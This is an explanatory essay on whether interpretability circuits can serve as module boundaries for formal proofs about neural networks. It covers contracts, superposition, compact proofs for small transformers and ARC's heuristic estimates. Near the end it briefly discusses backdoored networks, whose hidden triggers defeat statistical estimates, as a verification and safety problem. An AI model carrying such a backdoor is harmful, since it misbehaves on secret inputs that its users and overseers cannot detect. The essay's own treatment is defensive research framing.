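# Can circuits found by interpretability serve as module boundaries for proofs about neural networks?

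## What a module boundary must provide, and what a circuit is

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property, for example that two trains never receive a green signal for the same stretch of track. For a large system, engineers usually split the system into modules, prove a statement about each one, and then show that the statements together imply the property. This works in ordinary software and hardware because a module interacts with the rest of the system only at known places, such as the arguments of a function or the pins of a chip.

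A trained neural network has no marked module boundaries. Training adjusts the network's weights (its numerical parameters, sometimes billions of them) until the outputs fit the training data, and no designer assigns a role to any group of weights. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers therefore treat most networks as monoliths. Layers and channels divide a network structurally, but it is unclear whether those divisions match units of meaning.

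Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks, offers other ways to divide a network. Its researchers describe circuits, which are subgraphs of a network's computation that produce a particular behaviour, and features, which are directions in the network's internal activity that each represent one concept. The question is whether these parts can serve as modules in a proof.

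Existing proofs that combine a neural network with other components place the module boundary around the whole network. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes an architecture in which a specialised solver proves that the network meets a specification, and a theorem prover then handles the surrounding physical system using only that specification. Using circuits as modules would require boundaries inside the network.

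### Contracts and the assume-guarantee rule

A contract is a statement about one module: whenever the inputs satisfy a stated assumption, the outputs satisfy a stated guarantee. Take a module F that receives a number $x$ and computes $u = 2x + 1$, and a module H that receives $u$ and computes $y = 10 - u$. Their contracts might be these:

- F: if $0 \le x \le 3$, then $1 \le u \le 7$.
- H: if $0 \le u \le 8$, then $2 \le y \le 10$.

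An engineer can prove each contract without looking at the other module. To join them, the engineer must also check that H's assumption covers every value F's guarantee allows. The interval $[1, 7]$ lies inside $[0, 8]$, so the two contracts together imply that $y$ lies between 2 and 10 whenever $x$ lies between 0 and 3.

Now suppose the engineer had proved H's contract only for $0 \le u \le 6$. Both contracts would still be true, but they would no longer combine, because $x = 3$ gives $u = 7$ and H's contract does not cover that value. The engineer would have to prove more about H or restrict $x$ to at most 2.5.

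The combined result is also looser than the true range. Substituting one formula into the other gives $y = 9 - 2x$, which stays between 3 and 9. Because contracts discard detail, some properties of a system do not follow from the contracts of its parts.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, give the general form, the assume-guarantee rule. If $M_1$ has property $P$ under assumption $A$, and the rest of the system, $M_2$, always satisfies $A$, then the whole has property $P$:

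$$M_1 \models A \rightarrow P \quad\text{and}\quad M_2 \models \text{true} \rightarrow A \quad\Longrightarrow\quad M_1 \parallel M_2 \models P$$

Their example is a car that must stop at a red light. One contract requires the brakes and the vehicle to bring the velocity to zero within three seconds if the variable *Class* equals red. A second requires the neural network that classifies camera images to give every image within a certain distance of a known example the same label as that example. Neither proof needs the other part's full state space. They say the main challenge is finding suitable assumptions and guarantees, which is typically "a difficult manual process". Interpretability might help here, since a correct account of what some part of a network computes is a natural candidate for $A$.

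A network can be cut without interpretability. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) describes a method that splits a network at a chosen layer, computes an interval for every unit at the cut, and then analyses only the second half, over all combinations of values in those intervals. This is the F and H example with one interval per unit. The method is sound, but the box of intervals usually contains combinations that the first half never produces. If the first half outputs the same number twice, $u_1 = u_2 = x$ with $x$ between 0 and 1, then $u_1 - u_2$ is always 0, but the box only shows that it lies between −1 and 1. Over a wide layer, this looseness can make the bound useless. Interpretability would have to supply a better cut, with fewer variables and a tighter description of how they relate.

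### Four requirements

The F and H proof depends on four properties of the boundary between them. A circuit or a set of features needs the same four properties to serve as a module.

1. The variables that cross the boundary have names and are few. In the example there is one, $u$. A name has to come with a rule for computing the variable's value from the network's activations, and the value has to mean what the next contract takes it to mean. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) includes this warning about contracts in general: they are insufficient if the interface does not preserve the meaning on which they depend. A braking contract that starts from "the light is red" is worthless if the variable in fact tracks the tail lights of the car ahead.

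2. The guarantee covers every input in a stated set. F's guarantee holds for all the infinitely many values of $x$ between 0 and 3. Păsăreanu and colleagues proved guarantees of this kind for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One of them covers every input within a distance of 0.28 of a stated point (the sum of the differences in five normalised sensor readings), and the network's advisory for all of them is "clear of conflict". The set may be small. It has to be explicit, and the proof has to leave no gaps in it.

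3. The surroundings influence the part only through the named variables. Suppose H really computes $10 - u + w$, where $w$ comes from some third module. With $w = 5$ the output can reach 15, the contract is false, and no amount of checking $u$ will reveal why. Ishii (2024), in *A Hypergraph-based Formalization of Hierarchical Reactive Modules and a Compositional Verification Method*, builds this into the definition of a module, which lists its input, output and state variables in full. Two modules are compatible only if no output or state variable belongs to both, and if the dependencies within one round of computation form no loop.

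4. Errors stay bounded when parts are chained. F and H are exact, whereas a human-readable account of a network part is usually an approximation. Say that each account is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and that each part can enlarge an error in its input by a factor of at most $L$. After $n$ parts the total error is at most $\varepsilon(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1})$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and twelve parts, that comes to 0.12 if $L = 1$ and to about 41 if $L = 2$. Twelve accounts that are each accurate to one part in a hundred may therefore prove nothing about the whole.

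### Why proofs about whole networks run out of reach

A verifier is software that proves a property of a network for all inputs in a set or finds a counterexample. Much of the difficulty of verification comes from the network's units. A ReLU, the most common unit in the networks that verifiers handle, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, and a verifier may have to consider both cases for each ReLU. Verifying such networks is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take time exponential in the size of the network in the worst case. *Learning to Split* (2025) attributes most of the gap between the networks that verifiers can handle and the networks in real use to this result.

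Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and so $2^{300}$ combinations of modes, roughly $10^{90}$. Ten modules of 30 ReLUs each would have about eleven billion combinations in total. This comparison overstates the benefit of modules, because good verifiers rule out most combinations without checking each one and because contracts lose detail at each boundary. It still shows why people want modules, since verifying them separately means adding their numbers of combinations instead of multiplying them.

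The annual competition for neural network verifiers gives a rough idea of what they can currently handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a transformer benchmark with two image classifiers of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers deliberately made them narrow and only two or three layers deep. Verifiers have to prove only that a classifier's label for an image stays the same when each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

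Another benchmark uses six convolutional image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. Its designer tested 60,000 properties of these networks with the tool that later won the competition, allowing up to 1,000 seconds for each. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 of them, about 5 per cent, and on 14 per cent for the hardest network. Difficulty depends on the size and shape of the input set as well as the parameter count (the competition also includes queries on a classifier with 138 million parameters). But all these claims concern small neighbourhoods of single images, or similarly confined inputs.

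Language models pose a further problem because their inputs are strings, and changes to a string cannot be made arbitrarily small. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states that a sound verifier that can only query the model needs, in the worst case, at least one query for each string up to length $n$, and the number of such strings grows as the vocabulary size to the power $n$. With the 50,257 tokens (words and word pieces) of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, there are about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens. A proof about all of them has to use the model's internal structure and a compact description of the input set.

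### The transformer and its shared vector

Language models are transformers, and most circuit research uses the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model turns each input token into a vector. A series of blocks updates these vectors, and a final step converts them into logits, which are scores for every possible next token. Each block has an attention layer and an MLP layer. The attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, which move information between positions in the text. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then copies a transformed mixture of the information at those positions. The MLP layer, an ordinary feed-forward network, works on each position separately.

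Both kinds of layer read from and write to the residual stream instead of passing their output directly to the next layer. The stream is one running vector per position, the sum of the original token vector and everything previous layers have added. A layer reads by applying a linear map to the stream and writes by adding a vector to it.

This makes the third requirement doubtful. H received only one number from F, but a head in the tenth block receives a sum to which every earlier head and MLP layer has contributed. Elhage and colleagues note that information persists in the stream unless some layer deletes it. They describe the resulting connections between layers as virtual weights. The virtual weights between two layers are the product of the matrix with which the earlier layer writes and the matrix with which the later layer reads, and they measure how much the later layer picks up the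 earlier one's output. Such a product exists for every pair of layers, however far apart, and a twelve-block model has 66 pairs even if we count only blocks.

Taken literally, Ishii's compatibility condition also fails, because all components write to the same variable. We can repair this by treating each component's contribution as a separate variable and the residual stream as their sum. The boundary of a late component then includes the output of every earlier component, which meets the third requirement but makes the first harder to meet.

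The size of the residual stream gives some hope for module boundaries. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with only 64 or 128. Elhage and colleagues observe that heads can therefore easily write to disjoint subspaces and not interact. If the virtual weights between two components are exactly zero, the earlier one has no direct effect on the later one for any input, and we can prove this from the weights alone.

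A transformer has too many neurons for each to have its own subspace of the residual stream. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and halfway through a 50-layer model there are a hundred times as many neurons upstream as dimensions to carry their outputs. Layer normalisation, which Elhage and colleagues set aside for simplicity, also rescales the stream before each read by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so even components in disjoint subspaces affect one another's scale. A proof about a real transformer therefore has to bound the influence that bypasses the named variables, because that influence will seldom be zero.

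### Features and superposition

A network's existing units are poor candidates for named variables. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and that whole layers are too coarse. Researchers therefore look for features, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. In the usual model, the activation vector is a sum $h = f_1 w_1 + \dots + f_d w_d$, where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength on the current input. A contract could then refer to each $f_i$ as a variable.

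Superposition complicates this. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) brought the term into general use in interpretability to describe a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others, an error known as cross-talk.

The smallest case has two features in one dimension. Let both be zero or positive, and let the network store $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU applied to $h$ recovers $f_1$, and a ReLU applied to $-h$ recovers $f_2$, provided only one feature is active at a time. If both equal 1, $h = 0$ and both ReLUs output 0. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that as the features are active less often, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly by the usual statistical measure, while every linear readout leaves at least half of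 each feature's variance unexplained.

### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph $C$ of the network's computation graph $G$. The nodes may be neurons, attention heads or larger components, depending on how finely the researcher divides the network. To test a proposed circuit, researchers fix the activations of everything outside it and run what remains, a procedure called ablation or patching. The fixed values may be zeros, averages over many inputs, or activations recorded on another input. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's output then matches the full network's, by a stated measure such as the mean squared difference.

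A faithful circuit can still fall short of being a module, and a toy example from the same paper helps show why. Six components compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $x_2 \oplus x_2$ from two bits, where $\oplus$ is exclusive or. The network outputs the exclusive or of all six, which equals $x_2$ because everything else cancels. The first component alone is a perfectly faithful circuit, since it gives the right output on all four inputs when the others are set to zero. The second and fourth together are also perfectly faithful, and they share no component with the first.

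Nothing is set to zero when the network runs normally, so a proof that derives the output from the first component must also show that the other five cancel on every input. That is a fact about components outside the circuit. Ablation removes outside influences only during an experiment, whereas the third requirement needs them to be absent or small in normal operation. Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because in some models later components compensate for its removal (self-repair).

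### Claims about averages and claims about every input

Most published evidence for circuits consists of distribution-level claims, which concern average behaviour over sampled inputs. A universal claim concerns every input in a stated set. Hadad and colleagues write the universal version of faithfulness as

$$\forall z \in \mathcal{Z}: \quad \lVert f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta$$

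where $f_G$ is the full network, $f_C$ is the circuit with everything outside it fixed at the values $\alpha$, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the input set and $\delta$ is the tolerance. They use a network verifier to certify statements of this form for circuits in image classifiers. The more common test samples some inputs, averages the difference, and asks whether the result falls below a threshold.

The example of two features in one dimension shows how much these claims can differ. Suppose each feature is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the other, and has the value 1 when active. The ReLU reading of $f_1$ is wrong only when both are active, which happens on one input in ten thousand. The distribution-level claim "the reading is correct on 99.99 per cent of inputs" is therefore true, but the universal claim "the reading equals $f_1$ on every input" is false. A researcher who tests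 a thousand random inputs has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no error. If the next component's contract assumes a correct reading, it guarantees nothing on the remaining inputs, and an adversary who can choose the input can pick one of them.

Lee and colleagues similarly point out that two classifiers can have equal test accuracy and still disagree near the decision boundary, where a tiny change of input flips the predicted class. When they decomposed trained classifiers and examined inputs close to that boundary, language transformers mostly kept their behaviour, but vision models often did not. This is a stricter test than accuracy on ordinary data, but it still checks only samples, and they consider direct verification of the universal version computationally infeasible.

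Distribution-level claims can be chained to a limited extent. If one part works on 99 per cent of inputs, and the next works on 99 per cent of the outputs the first produces, then both work at least 98 per cent of the time. The second condition is easy to violate. If a researcher measures a component while holding the rest of the network at its average activations, the component may receive inputs that never occur in normal operation, so the 99 per cent from that experiment may not hold in the running network.

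## A transformer that finds the largest number: accuracy proved through its circuits

Some transformers are small enough to run on every possible input, so a researcher can compare the accuracy guaranteed by a circuit-based proof with the true accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 such models for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The models differ only in their random seed. In the task, called Max-of-4, each model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63, each a single token, and has to output the largest. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and the models get 99.92 per cent of them right on average.

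The researchers wanted to prove a lower bound on that accuracy with much less computation than running the model on all 16.8 million inputs. They call such a proof compact. The first part is an ordinary mathematical argument that a certain program, given any model of this design, returns a number no higher than the model's true accuracy. The second part is a run of that program on the model in question. The argument is short and covers every model of this design, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run. A program that always returns 0 is valid but useless, and one that tries every input returns the exact accuracy but saves no computation. A program that gives a useful bound with less computation needs some knowledge of how the model works.

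### Three paths from input to output

The model has one attention head, no MLP layer and no layer normalisation, and its residual stream has 32 dimensions. With so few parts, the logits are exactly the sum of what arrives along the possible routes, which Gross and colleagues group as Elhage and colleagues did:

$$\text{logits} = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\text{QK}/\sqrt{32}\right)\cdot \text{OV} + \text{direct path}$$

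The QK circuit (for query and key) computes a score for each of the four positions from the token there and the last token of the sequence. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, each proportional to the exponential of its score. The OV circuit (for output and value) determines how much the head adds to each of the 64 logits for each token it attends to. The direct path carries the last token's own contribution along the residual stream, bypassing the head. Each of the three is a product of weight matrices and, apart from small terms for position, can be written out as a 64-by-64 table.

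Scores in the QK table rise by about 1.24 for each step up in the value of the token being scored, and hardly depend on the last token. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the scores, so the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it. The researchers confirmed this pattern with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces, each a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, and orders them by size. The largest piece of the QK table has a size (singular value) of about 7,800 and the second about 13, so the largest piece, which encodes how large a token is, accounts for nearly everything in the table.

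The OV table has large values on its diagonal, so attending to a token mainly raises that token's own logit. This copying fails for numbers below about 7, but that can matter only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in fewer than two sequences in ten thousand. The direct path and the position terms are small. Setting the QK circuit's position terms to zero changed average accuracy from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

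Suppose the input is 12, 50, 7, 48. The head puts about 92 per cent of its attention on 50 and nearly all the rest on 48, and the logit for 50 is highest. The hard inputs are those where other numbers are close to the largest. With three 49s and one 50, the 50 gets only about 53 per cent of the attention.

### Checking 87,360 cases instead of 16.8 million

The head's output is a weighted average of what the four tokens contribute. A weighted average is worst when all the weight is on the worst item. That worst case gives a useless accuracy bound of 0 per cent here, because it allows the head to ignore the largest number and get the answer wrong. Gross and colleagues therefore proved a finer bound that accounts for how much attention each token can actually receive.

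In this proof, a pure sequence has at most three distinct tokens, which are the largest, the last and one other. Take the input 10, 40, 25, 31, whose largest token is 40 and whose last is 31. The relevant pure sequences contain 40 and end in 31, and their other two places hold any mix of 40, 31 and one other token, either 10 or 25. One example is 10, 10, 40, 31. Under the theorem, the model is right on the original input if a slightly relaxed version of it is right on all of these pure sequences.

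There are 87,360 ways to choose the largest, the last and the third token. For each, the program uses the worst-case token order and number of copies of the third token. The researchers call this the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about $2^{25}$ operations, against $2^{47}$ for trying every input, and certifies an accuracy of 95.3 per cent on average. The models also get nearly all of the remaining 4.7 per cent or so of inputs right, but the proof does not certify them.

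An accuracy figure sounds like a distribution-level claim, but the program reaches it by certifying whole groups of inputs and counting their members, and within a certified group the model is right every time. That meets the requirement of a stated input set covered in full. It also means that an engineer who expects a different mix of inputs can reweight the groups without a new proof. (The mathematics assumes exact real numbers. Gross and colleagues leave the rounding errors of computer arithmetic to future work.)

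### Summarising each circuit separately

In the cubic proof, the program still combines all three paths in each of the 87,360 cases, so the paths are not yet modules with their own contracts. Reducing the computation further requires summarising each path separately and then combining the summaries.

They do this by pessimal ablation, which gives the parts that an explanation leaves out the values that hurt the model most, rather than zeros or averages. If the model still answers correctly, those parts cannot cause an error on any input in the group. For example, the direct path adds a slightly different amount to each logit depending on the last token. The program finds the largest amount that any last token could add to each logit and uses those amounts in every case. Pessimal ablation can meet the third requirement when outside influence is small but not zero.

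The treatment of small tokens comes closest to a contract between circuits. In the model that the researchers examined most closely, attending only to the largest token usually puts the right logit at least 7 above every other. A smaller token can typically raise some wrong logit by as much as 43 relative to another, but the head gives it less attention. If the token is one step below the largest, the effect falls to about 13, which may still be enough to cause an error. At three steps below it is about 1.1, and at four about 0.3. So if every other token is at least three or four steps below the largest, it hardly matters which tokens they are, and the proof can cover them all with one worst case.

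The contract assumes a gap of this size and guarantees the limit on the push. The program uses a table of gaps, most of them between 1 and 5, and counts any input with a token inside the gap as wrong, which gives up about 6.9 per cent of inputs. The obvious way to find the table takes longer than trying every input, though the researchers expect that it would be easy to speed up. The proof only has to include the check that the table is right, so a compact proof can be quick to check even if it is slow to find.

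Adding the worst cases of two circuits can give a far too pessimistic bound when both depend on the same variable. Suppose one term is $k(y)$ plus a small error and another is $-k(y)$ plus a small error, where $k$ ranges from 0 to 10 and each error is at most 0.1. The sum is never below −0.2. But the first term's minimum is about 0 and the second's is about −10, at different values of $y$, so adding them gives a bound of about −10. The "mean+diff" trick averages the first term over its other variable, which gives a value close to $k(y)$, and moves that average into the second term before taking the minima. The bound is then no worse than −0.4. In the Max-of-4 proofs, this rearrangement alone raises the certified accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

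| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic, with pure sequences | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic, each path summarised | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 |
| The same without mean+diff | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 |
| Rank-one QK circuit | $2^{22}$ | 0.675 |
| Rank-one QK circuit and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 0.610 |
| QK error bounded factor by factor | $2^{21}$ | 0.316 |
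| QK error and direct path bounded factor by factor | $2^{21}$ | 0.283 |

The operation counts, which Gross and colleagues round to powers of two, stop falling at about $2^{21}$. The proofs further down the table avoid work that would matter in a model with a larger vocabulary, but they save almost nothing with 64 tokens and 32 dimensions. They also all include one computationally heavy step, multiplying together the matrices of the OV circuit. The researchers found no way to bound the circuit without this step, and they take this as a sign that they do not understand how the circuit copies 64 tokens through 32 dimensions.

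The methods carry over to longer sequences. For models that find the largest of twenty numbers, trying every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, while the cubic proof certifies an accuracy of 88.4 per cent in under two minutes. This is good evidence that knowledge of a circuit can replace an infeasible amount of checking. The table gives less support for using circuits as module boundaries, because certified accuracy drops by 25 percentage points when the program summarises each path separately, and by another 36 when it also bounds the QK circuit's error factor by factor.

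For the same amount of computation, better interpretations help to prove tighter bounds. The researchers measured how closely the rank-one account fit each model by the ratio between the first and second pieces of its QK table, and models with a higher ratio tended to get tighter bounds. The relationship was loose, and even in the type of proof where it was clearest, the ratio explained only about 41 per cent of the variation in the bounds.

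### How small errors add up

The drop from 67.5 to 31.6 per cent in the table comes from errors that are tiny in practice. The general mechanism is easiest to see in a chain of parts.

Let part $i$ turn its input into an output by the function $g_i$, and let $h_i$ be the human-readable account of that part. As in the fourth requirement, each account is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on any given input, and each part enlarges a difference by a factor of at most $L$. Write $x_i$ for the true value after part $i$, $y_i$ for the value according to the accounts, and $e_i$ for the largest possible difference between them. Then

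$$|x_i - y_i| \le |g_i(x_{i-1}) - g_i(y_{i-1})| + |g_i(y_{i-1}) - h_i(y_{i-1})| \le L\,e_{i-1} + \varepsilon$$

The first term is the old error, amplified, and the second is the new error of this part's account. Starting from $e_0 = 0$ with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 2$, the bound runs 0.01, 0.03, 0.07, 0.15 and so on, a little more than doubling each time. After $n$ parts it is

$$e_n \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}$$

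and twelve parts bring it to $0.01 \times 4095$, the total of about 41 mentioned with the fourth requirement. It does not matter where each $\varepsilon$ comes from. It may be the leftover of a rank-one approximation, or cross-talk at the point where a part reads a feature.

The total error in a real chain reaches 41 only if every error points in the direction that the next part amplifies most and all the errors push the same way. The factor $L$ is the amplification in the most sensitive direction, and a random error mostly points in other directions. If the errors were independent and the typical amplification were 1 instead of 2, the total would be around $0.01 \times \sqrt{12}$, or 0.035, more than a thousand times smaller than the bound. But a proof has to allow for 41 unless it also shows that the errors do not line up.

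Gross and colleagues ran into this inside a single circuit. The QK table is the product of four matrices, and multiplying them out is one of the computations a shorter proof has to avoid. Such a proof can instead keep the largest one or two pieces of each matrix and bound the effect of the rest. The remainders look like noise, with roughly normally distributed entries. The proof has to bound how far the product of these remainders can shift one token's score relative to another's. For comparison, one step in token value changes the score by about 7.

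| How the shift is bounded | Bound | In steps of token value |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out the remainders (exact value) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them in part, then bound the last product | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply them out, then use the largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the four largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Bound row differences one factor at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the four Frobenius norms (root of summed squares) | 2,732 | 390 |

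The true error is equivalent to less than a third of a step, so it almost never changes which token gets the most attention. Because the bound of 97 equals fourteen steps, a proof that uses it can certify the attention pattern only when the largest number is much larger than the others, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee. The simplest version, which uses a rank-one approximation of each factor and assumes the errors combine in the worst way, gives a trivial bound. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise, and suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why the noise stays small.

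They also tested whether the noise is as structureless as it looks. A hundred times, they replaced the entries of the four remainders with random numbers from a similar distribution. The shift averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher. They suggest that training does less to reduce noise among large numbers, because a large maximum usually has more room below it. The remainders therefore line up a little, but far too little to justify the worst-case bounds.

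### Modular addition and group multiplication

The Max-of-4 model has no MLP layer, and most of the neurons in a real transformer are in MLP layers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to one. Their model adds two numbers $a$ and $b$ and gives the remainder after division by 59. It is a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons, whose attention the designers fixed at one half for every token. Earlier researchers had worked out most of its algorithm:

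1. The model places each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to it: $ka$ for the first number and $kb$ for the second. It does this for a handful of different frequencies $k$.
2. Attention averages the two points. The average lies on the line through the centre at angle $k(a+b)/2$, and how far out it lies depends on $a-b$.
3. The MLP layer doubles the angle, giving $k(a+b)$.
4. The last step compares this with the angle $kc$ of each possible answer $c$. The score is proportional to $\cos(k(a+b-c))$, which is highest at the correct remainder.

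For the third step, the earlier researchers had only run the layer on all inputs and seen that the angle doubled. Yip and colleagues explain how it happens. Each neuron works mainly with one frequency and has a characteristic angle $\phi$ on its input side, and its output angle is almost exactly $2\phi$. With $s = k(a+b)/2$, the sum over the neurons then approximates an integral that mathematicians can evaluate exactly:

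$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(s+\phi)]\,\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(2s-kc)$$

Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve, as in numerical integration. The difference between the rectangles and the integral depends on how evenly the angles $\phi$ are spaced. The curve's slope is at most 2, so a rectangle of width $w$, evaluated at its middle, is off by at most $w^2/2$. For one frequency, the researchers measured an average spacing of 0.054, which corresponds to about 116 neurons. If the spacing were perfectly even, the total error would be at most 0.17, while the integral has an average size of about 0.42. The actual spacing is uneven, so the actual bound is looser.

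Yip and colleagues report non-vacuous bounds on the MLP's output, meaning that the error bound is smaller than the average size of the quantity it applies to. The program computes them from the weights without running the layer on all pairs of inputs. The interpretation held up in another 150 transformers. This layer looks like a better module than anything in the Max-of-4 model, because its input is an angle, its output is twice that angle, and the error has a formula. However, a bound on one layer does not by itself guarantee that the whole network answers correctly. The algorithm is also weak for any single frequency when $k(a-b)$ is close to $\pi$, because the averaged point then falls near the centre of the circle. The model makes up for this with secondary frequencies at twice the main ones, so a complete proof has to cover those as well.

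Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, obtained guarantees for whole networks. Their networks learn to combine two elements of a finite group, a set with a multiplication rule. In the main case, the elements are the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two of them means doing one after the other, and there are 14,400 possible pairs. Two earlier teams had published incompatible explanations of this kind of network.

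According to Wu and colleagues, the neurons fall into groups, each built around a small set of vectors that the rearrangements only permute. In the main example, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. If this description were exact, the network's score for an answer $z$ to the pair $x, y$ would depend only on $x^{-1} z y^{-1}$, so the margin between the right answer and the best wrong one would be the same for all 14,400 pairs.

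Their verifier program uses the explanation to construct an idealised network with this symmetry, computes its margin, and bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. If the margin for a pair exceeds this bound, the real network is proved correct on that pair. The program is sound for any explanation, because a wrong one lowers the accuracy bound without making it false. For the rearrangements of five objects, the program ran three times faster than trying every pair and certified at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the trained networks. The two earlier explanations on their own gave no useful bound.

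A threefold speed-up is small beside the cubic proof's speed-up of $2^{22}$, and more than half of the networks missed the 95 per cent mark. But attempting a proof separated explanations that had all looked plausible. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and singles out compact proofs as promising. (Jaburi also co-wrote the group study.) Compact proofs are useful for module boundaries because any mistake in the interpretation leads to a worse bound, so nobody has to trust the interpretation.

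### Estimates in place of worst-case bounds

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the Max-of-4 work, and its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* draws on that work to argue that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks, because a proof has to bound every possible interaction between parts, including those incidental to the behaviour. It compares the difficulty to proving that the digits of $\pi$ are evenly distributed. Everyone expects a tenth of them to be zeros, since no one has found a pattern that would make it otherwise, but no one has proved it.

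ARC proposes to reason about networks in the same way. A heuristic explanation gives a best guess on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and the guess changes if someone later finds more. One of ARC's examples concerns the third requirement. Suppose one neuron in an image classifier detects curves and feeds a later curve detector. To prove anything about the later neuron, a researcher must rule out that some other neuron cancels the signal. In a heuristic explanation, the researcher assumes there is no such neuron until someone finds one.

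ARC measures the quality of an explanation by surprise accounting. The total surprise, in bits, is the number of coincidences the explanation itself relies on plus the surprise that remains after it. ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, the output could have been either value on each of the 256 inputs, so the surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the final gate is an OR, which gives TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, adds 1 bit for the explanation but brings the total down to about 107. The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. This takes 23 bits to specify, one for each matching choice of gate, and leaves no surprise. The two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but here both are in bits and can be added.

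For the Max-of-K models, a draft from ARC follows roughly the same steps as the cubic proof, but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the estimates come much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds do, as expected, because the true errors are far below their worst case. But an estimate can be too low, as the randomisation test on the QK circuit shows. Treating those remainders as random gives a shift of 1.31, when the true value is 1.85. This is much closer than any of the bounds that take little compute, but a guarantee must not underestimate the shift.

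*Competing with sampling* (2025) describes ARC's shift to a more concrete target, which is to beat random sampling at predicting a network's outputs. This target is based on a conjecture that ARC calls the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work by current and former ARC researchers, states that whatever random sampling can estimate, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate at least as well. The talk reports that methods using a network's internals beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, and that the team has since moved to theory about simpler networks, such as MLPs with random weights. The research programme continues under a returning executive director, who calls it "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

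According to the summary in 4o4-ai's *Competing with sampling*, ARC accepts explanations as large and as incomprehensible to humans as the network itself, provided an algorithm can use them. Such an explanation might predict the network's behaviour very well but have no module boundary described by a few named variables.

The rule for combining contracts also fails when estimates replace worst-case bounds. In the earlier example, module F guaranteed an output of at most 7, and module H's contract covered inputs up to 8. Suppose we instead have only an estimate that F's output exceeds 8 on one input in a million. H's contract applies to the rest, but we don't know which inputs are the exceptions, and an attacker can search for them. The Max-of-4 programs count every group they cannot certify as wrong, so they also produce a list of inputs on which the model is proved correct. An estimate of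 average accuracy doesn't provide such a list, even when it is closer to the true accuracy.

How much this matters depends on who or what selects the inputs. For ordinary use, a good estimate of the failure rate may be more useful than a proven bound of 28 per cent. The estimate is less useful against an adversary, or when someone has deliberately hidden a flaw in the network. A backdoor, for example, makes a network misbehave when a secret trigger appears in its input. Its maker has tried to hide this structure, so the default assumption that there is no further structure would be wrong for such a network. ARC expects that researchers will have to search for explanations during training, partly to catch backdoors as they form. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* would prefer a less ambitious programme focused on testing the assumptions behind such statistical analyses, and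 the reply there calls this probably the best critique of the agenda so far.

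## A 2-SAT solver and a string editor: testing whether explained parts combine

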